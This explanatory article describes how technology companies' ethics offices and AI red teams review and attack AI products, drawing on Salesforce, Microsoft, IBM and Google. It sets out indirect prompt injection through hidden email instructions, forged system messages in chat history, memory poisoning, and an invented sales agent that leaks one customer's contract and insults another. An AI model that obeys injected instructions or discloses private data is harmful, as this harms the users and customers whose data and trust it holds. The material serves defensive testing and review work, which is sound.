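# How technology companies use ethics offices and security red teams to test AI systems

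## Why two different teams came to test the same AI products

Companies that sell AI software test it before customers use it, and some split the testing between two teams. A central ethical-use office sets rules for acceptable use of the company's technology and reviews products for harm to people. An offensive security team attacks its own employer's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers, has both. Microsoft also has an ethics office, called the Office of Responsible AI, but a single AI Red Team tests for both harm to people and security weaknesses.

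This testing is usually called red teaming. Testers probe an AI system as an attacker would, or as a user might by accident, to find harmful behaviour or security weaknesses. It is part of the AI safety work that companies do on their own models and products, which is separate from government evaluations and from research into whether future systems might escape human control. In 2023 guidance for security professionals, Microsoft distinguished two levels of red teaming. Testers can probe a base model such as GPT-4, which shows early on how people might misuse it, or a finished application, which includes the model and everything around it.

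Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that even this is too narrow. They say red teams originally questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas many AI companies attack something they have already built. This is a fair criticism of security testing, but it applies less to ethical-use offices, which also question products at the design stage.

### Language models, agents and two ways to fail

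A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can also take actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or booking a meeting. Developers add guardrails, which are filters, instructions or permission checks that stop bad inputs, outputs or actions. For example, a guardrail might block abusive language or prevent the agent from opening files that its user has no right to open.

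A business can connect an AI sales agent to its customer database and email. The agent picks out people who have shown some interest in the product, reads what the database holds on them, and writes to them. It answers simple questions, schedules calls and passes hard questions to a human salesperson. Salesforce sells one such agent, the Agentforce Sales Development Representative. The company's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) reviews the product and lists leaked customer data and biased answers among the risks.

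A security engineer would look for the leak first. An attacker could cause it by prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, the assistant obeys it, and the user sees a malicious link in the summary. This works because language models often struggle to distinguish the system's instructions from the data they are processing. The sales agent is an easy target because it reads strangers' replies every day, and one of those replies could contain an instruction to list every other customer in the region.

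A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as help with a crime. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, and an attacker may use both together.

The sales agent can also fail without an attacker. It might offer the full package to men and the starter package to women because old sales records contain that pattern. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* gives a milder example, in which a marketer asks for a list of people likely to buy sneakers and the model assigns those people an age or a gender instead of relying on what they had viewed or bought. A user who types "Acme Kinc" instead of "Acme Inc." may also get an answer that causes problems. Salesforce calls ordinary use that accidentally produces a harmful result benign misuse, and distinguishes it from malicious use, which is a deliberate attack.

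A security impact is damage to systems or data, such as stolen records. A responsible AI harm is harm to people from what a system says or decides. Malicious use and benign misuse can each cause either one. Suppose a buyer named Ruth writes back to the sales agent to ask why her offer has no discount. The agent searches the database for a justification and replies that the discount went to a Mr Dunn at another firm, who signed for a larger sum, and that it had assumed from her first name that she was an assistant with no budget of her own. The email discloses one customer's contract, which is a security impact, and insults another because of her sex, which is a responsible AI harm.

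Ruth had asked a reasonable question, but a competitor posing as a customer could have typed the same words hoping to see Mr Dunn's contract. The agent would have had little way to tell the two people apart. A security engineer reading the email afterwards would notice the contract, while a reviewer from the ethics office would probably notice the remark about the assistant.

Ruth is invented, but agents do reveal private data in conversations about unrelated topics. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent called Muse passed on strangers' bank balances during a chat about fishing.

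### Ethics offices and the disputes of 2018

Ethics offices came out of arguments about customers. In June 2018, while the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border, more than 650 Salesforce employees petitioned their chief executive, Marc Benioff, over contracts with US Customs and Border Protection. Meyer (2018), in *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities*, described the contracts as covering human resources software and tools for managing border activities. The employees objected to who used the software and what for, not to a defect in it. Workers at Microsoft and Amazon were making similar demands, and Google had decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone footage.

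Benioff declined to cancel the contracts (Fortune, 2018), but Salesforce promised $1 million to organisations helping the separated families. The same year he announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. On 10 December Salesforce (2018) named Paula Goldman, from the investment firm Omidyar Network, as the office's first head. She started on 7 January 2019 and, according to Salesforce, reported to the chief equality officer, which placed her well apart from the people who test software for security holes. She still held the post when she discussed testing AI agents in IT Brew's *What experts think about Agentforce’s data privacy* (2025).

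Accounts differ somewhat on whether the petition led to the office. Principia Advisory's *Pioneering technology, responsibly* says that employees' questions about the border contract prompted Benioff to create an office that would spot such issues early. Principia, a consultancy that helped Salesforce write its principles, was advertising its work. Salesforce's own history of the office refers to an "inflection point" for the industry and doesn't mention the border. The timing makes Principia's account easy to believe.

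Salesforce was typical. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who handled ethics at large technology companies, either as a formal job or as a personal mission. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason such roles existed. That pressure had built up over several scandals, including the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election, racial bias in facial recognition, and tools for the battlefield and immigration enforcement. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Metcalf and colleagues also point out that the new ethics staff had no established methods or measures, which put them at a disadvantage compared with legal and security staff.

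The dispute over customers has continued and now involves AI agents. In February 2026 more than 1,400 Salesforce employees signed a letter urging Benioff to drop potential business with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Mint's *Over 1,400 Salesforce employees urge tech giant to drop business with ICE* (2026). Press reports had said Salesforce offered the agency AI to help it hire 10,000 agents faster and vet tip-line reports. TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave* adds that the letter's writers feared automating such work with Agentforce, Salesforce's line of AI agents, would breach the company's policy on ethical and humane use. Beyond the question they had raised in 2018 of who should have the software, employees also had to consider what an agent that sorts tips about people would decide.

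### Red teams, from war games to computers

Red teams are much older. Majumdar and colleagues trace them to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red pieces for the enemy. The English term seems to date from the Cold War. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour.

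Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems. Independent evaluators played the attacker and identified weaknesses for others to repair. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts to do much the same job. By the time anyone thought of testing AI this way, security specialists had decades of practice and a fairly settled definition of success, which was whether the tester got in.

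In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed extending red teaming to AI. Microsoft established its AI Red Team the same year. Bullwinkel and colleagues recall that the team at first concentrated on ordinary security vulnerabilities and on evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a fraudster might stretch the logo on a fake banking page so that an automated detector lets the page through. Offensive language and unfair treatment were not yet the team's main focus.

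The two efforts began in the same year but had little to do with each other. The nearest thing to a link is an analogy Goldman drew in Salesforce's history of her office, written during the COVID-19 pandemic. She compared the state of technology ethics to the 1980s, when worms and viruses forced the industry to adopt standard protections, including "mandatory red-teaming." She was recommending the security profession as an example to follow, and within a few years her staff were working alongside security professionals.

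### One text box for everybody

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, intruders and customers mostly reached a company's software in different ways. Intruders looked for stolen passwords or faulty code, while customers used the screens that the designers had provided. In a product built around a language model, both type into the same text box, and both often get text back. A single paragraph can contain both a leaked contract and a demeaning remark, as the agent's reply to Ruth did, so a tester looking for one may well find the other.

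*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) explains that users might get hateful or biased responses from a model, on purpose or inadvertently, so red teams try to get them first. This work is broader than breaking into systems. Microsoft had to take it on early because it released an AI-powered Bing Chat in February 2023. Before the release, dozens of its security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours on the product. In its 2023 guidance, the company told security professionals to test for failures that regular users might meet as well as for attacks.

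At Microsoft, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar had formed the AI Red Team from cybersecurity experts, while Forough Poursabzi led researchers studying whether generative AI could harm society. The two groups joined forces and recruited others, including a linguist and a neuroscientist, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024).

Such additions make sense because, as Gillespie and colleagues observe, employees who red-team AI may have little training in languages, culture, history, law or ethics. Yet much of what they look for, including hate speech, harassment and encouragement of self-harm, is what social media moderators have handled for years. Someone who is good at breaking into databases has no special ability to judge whether an email would humiliate its recipient, nor does an ethics reviewer who has never written an attack have any special ability to break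 into a database. The teams have a reason to test together because they use the same text box, but companies have a reason to keep both because their skills differ.

The term "red teaming" came to cover more kinds of testing. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tried to get the largest language models to produce harmful content. That October, a US executive order, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming to cover both security vulnerabilities and "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Feffer and colleagues found the definition strikingly vague. It did not specify which risks the testing should catch, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. They compared six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that some targeted specific risks, such as those to national security, while others covered anything "harmful". *Organization Matters*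 (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study based on interviews with 17 practitioners in China, also describes how the lines between red teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation are blurring.

At Salesforce, the ethics and security teams each do some of the other's work. The responsible AI staff in the ethics office test for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attackers' techniques. Salesforce's *Ben Risher*, a profile of the engineer who leads ExploitAI, describes that team as a small group of security engineers who assess the company's models and products for technical, reputational and legal risk. Salesforce still kept two teams, and in 2024 they assessed the first version of its Copilot assistant, later renamed Agentforce, for security and ethics together, according to the company's *Automating the Adversary*.

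## What an ethical-use office does and how it reviews a product

Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use is responsible for guiding how the company designs, develops and uses its technology, so that the technology does good and limits harm. For AI products, the office mainly writes rules for customers and reviews new products before launch.

### Lawyers, privacy staff, advisers and researchers

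Several other groups in a large company do work that looks similar. Lawyers ask whether a product would break a law or a contract, while an ethical-use office also deals with choices the law leaves open. In 2017, for example, Salesforce decided not to develop facial recognition because of concerns about accuracy, bias and privacy, although other companies were selling it lawfully. Salesforce now presents this as a case study in ethical-use policy, though it made the decision a year before the office existed. Lawyers also help the office update its policies.

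A privacy office oversees what personal data the company collects, where it sends that data, and how it answers people who ask to see their records. Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* treats privacy and cybersecurity as separate programmes from the ethics office's work. A privacy specialist would object at once to the disclosure of Mr Dunn's contract in the invented email to Ruth. The specialist might be less concerned by the remark that Ruth was probably an assistant with no budget, since the agent needed only her first name to make it.

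An outside advisory board gives advice but does not examine products day to day. Salesforce's Ethical Use Advisory Council is similar, though its members include executives and front-line employees as well as academics and people from civil society. The council advises the office, whose staff carry out the reviews.

AI safety researchers usually study how models behave in general, while the ethics office reviews a particular product with a launch date. The two can help each other. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing by AI developers, Salesforce says its AI Research team worked with its ethics office to assemble data for the filters that detect toxic and biased text.

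### The teams inside the office

Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* names three teams: Ethical Use Policy, Responsible AI and Technology, and Product Accessibility. The accessibility team checks that people with disabilities can use the products. Before the team worked on Agentforce, some main functions required a mouse, and screen readers lacked important information.

The policy team dates from 2019. It writes the rules for customers, responds to crises and handles individual cases. Salesforce introduced a separate AI Acceptable Use Policy in 2023 and revised it for agents in 2024. Among other things, customers may not use the company's generative AI to develop weapons, to make automated decisions with legal effects, or to predict someone's protected characteristics, such as race. They must also tell people when they are dealing with AI. Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents* highlights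 another rule, which prohibits giving the public individual medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional has reviewed and approved it.

To make a rule, the policy team studies existing law and other companies' policies, gathers views from inside and outside the company, and consults the advisory council. It then makes a recommendation to senior leadership, who can change it, and talks to customers about their needs before the rule takes effect. This team would handle the 2018 petitioners' question about who should have the software.

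The Responsible AI and Technology team deals with what the products do. Its product managers lead the reviews, working with the engineers building the product. They can call on a Testing, Evaluation and Alignment group, which tries to make the product misbehave. Salesforce's 2024 advertisement for a senior director to lead this group described a staff of responsible AI engineers and research scientists, so the ethics office has its own technical people.

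### The Trusted AI Review

A review begins when a product team submits a request and answers questions about what the AI will do, who it is for and what data it handles. Salesforce scores the answers to decide which products need a closer look, and by fiscal 2026 it had automated this sorting. The scores are reliable only if the answers are accurate and complete. If a team described the sales agent as a tool for drafting emails and forgot to mention that it also sends them, the product might get a lower score than it should.

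For a high-risk product, a product manager from the ethics office holds a kickoff meeting and opens a Slack channel. The manager finds out how people will use the product, what technology it contains and who it is for, then lists ways it could cause harm.

Each of these scenarios falls under a type of "sociotechnical harm", meaning harm from how a system and the people around it affect each other, as well as from faults in the code. Types include stereotyping and loss of opportunity, as when a student misses out because a college adviser relied on a faulty AI summary of the student's record. A fixed list of types helps reviewers consider harms that the product team may not have thought of.

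The manager then assesses each risk twice, once before anyone adds safeguards (the inherent risk) and once afterwards (the residual risk). Between the two assessments, the manager works with the product team and technical experts on mitigations, which may be a filter, a new instruction to the model, or a change to the product's design. Salesforce told the G7 scheme that it scores risks by severity and frequency.

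If it is unclear whether a mitigation works, the testing group tries it out. Salesforce also runs its models through standard benchmarks, but it admits that a toxicity score doesn't show how often a model will produce toxic text or how bad the text will be. Some models may also have been trained on the benchmark's questions. Testers therefore use a poor score to decide where to attack the model, then use the attacks to see what the failure looks like.

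The reviewers use both fixed thresholds and their own judgement to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They record the review in a standard template and file unresolved problems alongside the engineers' other bugs. Before deployment, Salesforce expects the product team to sign a statement that the product meets the company's responsible AI standards. Salesforce says teams "may retest" after an update, which is rather weak because a new model or a rewritten instruction can undo a safeguard that worked at launch.

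### One risk, worked through with invented numbers

Suppose the sales agent tends to offer men the full package and women the starter package. The scale, scores and test results in this example are invented. The reviewer rates severity from 1 to 5 and gives this risk a 3, because the customer gets a worse offer but can recover from it. The reviewer also rates frequency from 1 to 5. A 2 means the failure occurs in up to 1% of relevant conversations, a 3 means over 1% and up to 5%, and a 4 means over 5% and up to 20%. The reviewer multiplies the two ratings, and the office accepts a result of 6 or less.

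The testers write 300 pairs of enquiries that are identical except for the first name. Without safeguards, the agent offers the starter package to only the woman in 36 pairs (12%) and to only the man in none. Frequency is therefore 4, and the inherent risk is 3 × 4 = 12.

The product team adds an instruction telling the model not to make assumptions about a customer's sex. The testers repeat the exercise and find 6 failures, or 2%, which brings the score down to 3 × 3 = 9. That is still too high, so the team changes the software to withhold the first name until the agent has chosen a package. This time the testers find no failures.

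The true failure rate could still be above zero after 300 pairs with no failures. A common statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Here that limit is 3/300, or 1%, which is just low enough to justify a frequency of 2 and a residual risk of 3 × 2 = 6. After only 100 pairs without a failure, the limit would have been 3%, and the product would still have been over the threshold.

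Severity stays at 3 throughout because making the bad offer rarer does not reduce the harm to a woman who receives it. Since the paired enquiries differ only in the first name, the test would miss bias that works through something else, such as job titles that more women hold.

Salesforce has published a few before-and-after figures. In one case, it worked with a firm that installs its software for clients and reduced the share of biased outputs from 69% to 4%. That is a large improvement, but the company does not report how many outputs the percentages are based on, and a 4% rate could still affect many people.

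### The review of the sales agent

Salesforce's review of its Agentforce Sales Development Representative, published in February 2025, identifies five risks. In the table, a "lead" is a possible customer the agent emails.

| Risk | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| A lead uses offensive language and the agent responds inappropriately | The agent stays professional and stops emailing the lead |
| A lead asks a culturally sensitive question, for example about religious dress, and gets a biased answer | The agent looks up relevant material before answering, and refers the lead to a salesperson if it cannot answer confidently |
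| The agent leaks customer data or information about other leads | Permission checks limit the data that the agent can share |
| The agent sends emails that no sales manager has approved | Emails wait in batches before going out, so that a manager can read them, and unfamiliar subjects go to a person |
| An attacker uses prompt injection to manipulate the agent or extract data | The software identifies and blocks malicious or off-topic requests |

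The agent must also identify itself as an AI in every message and let people opt out.

Salesforce's security team validated that two components prevent data leaks: a topic classifier, which sorts messages by subject, and a reasoning engine, which determines what the agent should do next. Salesforce also mentions testing and "security validations" for prompt injection but doesn't say which team did them. It doesn't report the number of attacks tried or the success rate for either risk.

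Ruth's email shows why the numbers would be useful. She asked a sales agent about a discount, which is on topic, so a classifier that sorts by subject would probably let her question through. The permission check might not help either. A salesperson may be entitled to see Mr Dunn's contract, and an agent working with that salesperson's permissions could open it and then quote it to Ruth. Salesforce says the agent won't share data beyond a user's access level, but Ruth is a stranger writing by email and has no access level.

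Salesforce's platform can mask personal details before it sends text to another company's language model, but the company notes in the same report that it has disabled this masking for agents.

The fourth risk was the one Salesforce had not fully dealt with. The software stored each email in the record of the lead who received it, which made it hard for a manager to see what the agent was doing overall. Salesforce acknowledged this and said it was still developing dashboards and other oversight tools. The delay before sending gave a manager the chance to catch a rude email, but a polite offer of the starter package would look normal. The manager would notice the bias only by comparing emails across many leads' records.

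Salesforce deserves some credit for publishing the flaw. In fiscal 2026 it introduced Agentforce Observability, which monitors when agents hand conversations over to people and should help with part of the problem.

The same 2025 report describes a second review, of a feature that summarises students' records for college advisers. The reviewers worried that the summaries would repeat prejudices in the advisers' notes. The product team told the model to stick to facts and avoid assumptions about demographics, and Salesforce approved the feature after some bias testing. The reviewers suggested that the ethics office's own testers test further for bias, but Salesforce doesn't say whether they did.

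Later reviews led to larger design changes. Salesforce's *Responsible AI in practice* describes an agent that takes complaints from the public for government bodies. Reviewers found that it could mishandle reports of abuse, and that customers might switch it on without adapting it to their needs. Salesforce restricted the sensitive types of complaint and let people ask for a human at any point. It also removed the ready-made settings, which would probably have helped it sell the agent quickly, so that each customer has to configure the agent deliberately.

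In another case, a student recruitment agent estimated which courses a college would accept from a student's previous institution. Small differences in course names could make it report no match. The developers replaced approximate text matching with structured data and labelled the results as estimates. This was an ordinary accuracy problem, but a student who believed the wrong answer might have repeated a course or applied elsewhere.

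### Six hundred reviews a year

In fiscal 2026 (February 2025 to January 2026), Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing capabilities before deployment. In the report that gives these figures, the company also mentions "over 600" reviews of its AI products and features, although most of them concerned AI for internal use.

That is about 12 reviews a week, so the office can hardly have examined every case as closely as it did the sales agent. Automated sorting picks out higher-risk cases for the product managers, who bring in the testing group "where appropriate". Salesforce does not say how many cases reached either stage or how many it turned down. By September 2024, it had completed a total of 21 red-teaming exercises on its generative AI, two of them with outside testers. A review may therefore involve no red-teaming.

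Salesforce's second annual report on trusted AI, from May 2026, covers the process in more detail than the first. It summarises the process as five standard stages: intake, triage, review, testing and implementation. During implementation, product teams build the safeguards into the product and continue to track them after release.

### Microsoft's written Standard

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI relies more than Salesforce does on written requirements that product teams apply to their own work. Its central document, the Responsible AI Standard, turns broad principles such as fairness and transparency into requirements for every AI project. Every division has "champions", employees who advise colleagues and review their assessments, so the office does not have to send its own staff into each project the way Salesforce does for high-risk products.

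According to Microsoft, engineers in its IT division register a new AI system while they are still designing it. Before launch, they complete a release assessment, which covers the data the system will use, the harms it might cause and the planned safeguards. If the system includes generative AI or has a sensitive use, experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams also take part. Microsoft's AI Red Team, rather than the office, carries out test attacks on the product.

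The Standard dates from 2019, and Microsoft has now rebuilt it with the help of more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the new version has one chapter for AI that the company develops and, for the first time, another for AI that it obtains from other companies and deploys. The developer chapter distinguishes between models, platform services for building AI, and finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply and others that apply only in particular scenarios, such as when a product contains an agent.

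One set of scenario requirements covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Developers must take steps to stop these chatbots from acting as if they were human, and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young people get stronger protection. The new structure lets Microsoft add rules like these for a new type of product without rewriting everything else.

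The office also advises on what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. A team must consult it if a foreseeable use or misuse of a system could do any of the following:

- Seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could.
- Cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- Restrict someone's human rights, for example through cameras that discourage people from assembling in public.

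Ruth's missing discount probably wouldn't meet any of these criteria. The student summaries might, because an adviser's opinion can affect what a student goes on to do. Microsoft has handled over 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30% of that year's cases were systems built for particular customers. In those cases, the office can consider who wants the technology and why, much as the protesting employees had asked in 2018. More than 30% involved agents or other systems that act with some autonomy.

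Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same year, about four times Salesforce's total for fiscal 2026. The companies differ in size and may count a "review" differently, so the totals are weak evidence of which is more careful.

In 2025 the office started an Emerging Technologies programme to give teams early guidance on capabilities that its formal policies may not yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer for a user.

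### IBM's board and its focal points

IBM gives the central role to a committee, the Responsible Technology Board, which received its mandate in 2019 as the AI Ethics Board. Unlike Salesforce's advisory council, the board makes decisions. According to IBM, it brings together people from different disciplines to review the company's ethics policies, research, products and services.

In each IBM business unit, employees trained in AI ethics, called "focal points", do most of the early work. According to IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, they are the first to hear about a concern, and they assess it and handle low-risk cases themselves. Higher-risk cases get a formal assessment, and the focal points forward projects to the ethics board when it needs to review them.

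IBM also divides responsibilities differently from Salesforce, which runs privacy as a separate programme. According to an IBM article in Security Intelligence, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer co-chairs its ethics board with the company's AI ethics leader, who comes from the research division.

A focal point probably knows the unit's products and customers better than a central reviewer would. But the focal point also works for the unit that wants to sell the product, and if they wrongly judge a case to be low-risk, the board may never hear about it.

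## What an offensive security team does with an AI system

An ethical-use office depends heavily on what product teams tell it. An offensive security team also reads the design documents, but then it attacks the product to check whether the documents are accurate. If the developers believe a sales agent can't show one customer's records to another, a security tester will try to make it do so.

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries. An attack is authorised when the system's owner agrees to it beforehand and sets limits, which security staff call rules of engagement. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the limits on Google's AI Red Team. Its members may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages, and they may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They never touch real customer data, even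 when they find a flaw that would let them, so they set up synthetic accounts to attack.

Google's testers also keep a detailed log. They can point to it if anyone questions their conduct, and it helps the company's defenders tell an exercise from a real break-in. After the exercise, the testers compare the log with what the defenders noticed and missed.

### Penetration tests, red team operations, bug bounties and benchmarks

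In a penetration test, testers spend an agreed period looking for weaknesses in an agreed system, such as the sales agent and its link to the customer database. They exploit the weaknesses they find, which makes the results hard to dispute. If a tester posing as Ruth obtains Mr Dunn's contract, a real customer could too. A test that finds nothing is less informative, because the testers may have run out of time or the weakness may be in a neighbouring system outside the agreed scope.

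In a red team operation, testers start with something an attacker would want, such as a copy of the whole database, and take any route that gets them there. Salesforce hires separately for this work. Airkit's *Senior Offensive Security Engineer (Red Team)* (2026), a job notice listed under a start-up Salesforce bought, asks for someone who can combine several weaknesses to reach an attacker's goal, and rules out "checklist-driven testing". The job in Airkit's *Director* (2026) includes using a flaw in one product to get into the wider platform or a customer's systems. An operation can also show whether the defenders notice an intruder. But it is a poor way to count weaknesses, because a team that has found one way in has little reason to look for others.

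A bug bounty pays people who find and report security holes. Salesforce had put more than $23 million into its programme by April 2025, and it also encourages its own employees to report flaws. A bounty continues after launch and attracts people with methods the company's staff may not know. However, participants choose what to work on, so a lack of reports about a product may only mean nobody has looked at it.

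A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it good for comparing models. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that it can measure only the kinds of harm someone has already thought of. Most benchmarks also test a model on its own, without Mr Dunn's contract or the permissions a particular business has given its agent. At Microsoft, other teams run the safety benchmarks while the AI Red Team looks for what the benchmarks miss, and its findings can lead to new ones.

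Companies use these labels loosely. Much of what Microsoft calls AI red teaming resembles a penetration test, because the testers assess a particular product before release.

### Attacks that work some of the time

An attack that works once on ordinary software will usually work again, but a language model can reply differently to the same text, so an attack on it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, says in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that the same attack might work once in 100 attempts, or 90 times. Testers therefore measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

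Suppose a hidden instruction makes the sales agent reveal another customer's contract 1% of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably miss the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting a contract, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so even a 1% success rate is a serious problem. The attacker's real chances may be higher, because an attacker can reword the message after each failure.

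Red teams use software to avoid writing hundreds of test emails by hand. Microsoft built a free tool, PyRIT, that generates variations on an attack, sends them to the product and scores the replies. Salesforce has its own tool. PyRIT can use another language model to do the scoring. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this works well for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less well in fields such as medicine, where the team has to ask experts.

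Microsoft reported in 2026 that its researchers had found significant problems with the validity of common red-teaming metrics and with using one AI system to judge another. An attack success rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose, so an unskilled team can get a low rate even when the system is vulnerable.

### How Microsoft describes a finding

Microsoft's AI Red Team uses a standard scheme to describe what it finds. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the email assistant and the scammer's hidden instruction.

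| Part of the finding | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarises a user's email |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack, and the method used at each | Indirect prompt injection, by means of an email with a hidden instruction |
| Weakness | The fault that makes the attack possible | The language model struggles to tell the system's instructions from the contents of an email |
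| Impact | The damage that follows | The user clicks the link, which could steal data or install malicious software |

A tactic is a broad stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a way of carrying it out. Microsoft takes the names of both, where it can, from two public catalogues, ATT&CK for attacks on computer systems in general and ATLAS for attacks on AI. The team also records a procedure, meaning the steps needed to repeat the attack.

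Separating the weakness from the impact is useful. If the developers of the email assistant thought only about the impact, they might block that particular link, and the scammer would send a different one. The weakness would also let many other hidden instructions work, and no one can fully repair it at present. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model will produce arbitrary output if it reads untrusted text, and that it will reveal any private information in that text. The developers would therefore need several partial defences, such as screening incoming email, removing links from summaries and restricting what else the assistant can do. The product team is responsible for designing these, as the red team only identifies the risks.

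When testers plan an operation, they first decide what damage would matter most in the product, then work out how someone could cause it. They also consider the model's capabilities. For example, some large models can decode instructions disguised in a computer encoding, but a small model may not be able to, so testing it this way would waste time. Large models also tend to follow instructions better, which makes them more useful but can also make them easier to jailbreak.

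The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. If Microsoft's testers wrote up the sales agent's reply to Ruth, they would list a customer as the actor. If a competitor had typed the same words, they would change the actor but record the same weakness. This flexibility lets a single red team record both security impacts and responsible AI harms.

### More than 100 operations a year

Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018, and in 2021 the team still worked mainly on application security. Between 2021 and October 2024, it carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

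Microsoft says the team conducted 67 operations in 2024, including tests of every flagship model that the company added to its Azure OpenAI Service that year. In 2025 the team conducted more than 100. These figures don't measure how many weaknesses the team found or how serious they were.

Even at that pace, the team can test only a small part of the nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that Microsoft reviews in a year. An operation may cover several products, and the counts of operations and reviews come from different twelve-month periods, but the gap is large. The AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, concentrates on the highest-risk systems. Product teams attack their own systems with tools and guidance from the red team. This uses scarce specialists sensibly, but it leaves much of the testing to the people who built the product and want to release it.

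Microsoft says its AI Red Team and Sensitive Uses reviewers identified the main risks of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars for office workers. These risks included jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. The team building Cowork then ran its own tests and added safeguards. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Under that exception, someone who tells the agent to answer the morning's email may have approved replies that no human will read before they are sent.

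The red team also studies new attacks that agents make possible. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to remember something false, which may affect what it does long after the conversation has ended. A tester who starts a fresh conversation for every attack could easily miss this.

Microsoft accepts that its own staff cannot test for everything. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published on 27 July 2026, announced an External Red Team Alliance. The company has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is recruiting specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack to join its operations. The laboratories can spend the money as they like, so they shouldn't be counted as 18 additional teams testing Microsoft's products.

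### An old fault in a video application

Some weaknesses in AI products have nothing to do with AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an application that used generative AI to process videos. Its old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files, had a known type of flaw called server-side request forgery. This flaw lets an outsider make a trusted server send requests, including to places the outsider could not reach directly.

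The testers scanned the services the application used, then sent it a specially made video file. When the application processed the file, its response could reveal details of resources inside the private network. An attacker could have used this access to gain greater privileges in the system.

Better safety training would not have prevented the attack, because the testers never had to persuade the model of anything. A benchmark of the model would not have found the flaw either. The developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation was arguably the more valuable change, since it should also limit the damage from the next flaw someone finds in FFmpeg.

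In other cases an attacker gains control of the model because developers trusted data that a user can edit, a mistake web developers have known about for decades. Google Cloud describes a test in which its Mandiant security team found an exposed interface and used it to take control of a database server. The testers also noticed that the application sent each chat's history back to the server in a form that was easy to alter. They added false system messages to the history, and the language model treated these as genuine and let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts.

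One of Microsoft's operations combined both types of weakness. The testers first used prompts in less widely spoken languages to find functions inside the application. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand, without the computationally demanding mathematical methods used in much academic research on attacking AI. The founder of Microsoft's team concluded in SC Media that "traditional security exploits still rule."

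### Salesforce's ExploitAI team

Salesforce's counterpart is ExploitAI. Its leader, Ben Risher, previously searched for unknown software flaws and worked on red teams, according to Salesforce. Risher also specialised in fuzzing, feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to see what breaks. Salesforce now uses this method on language models.

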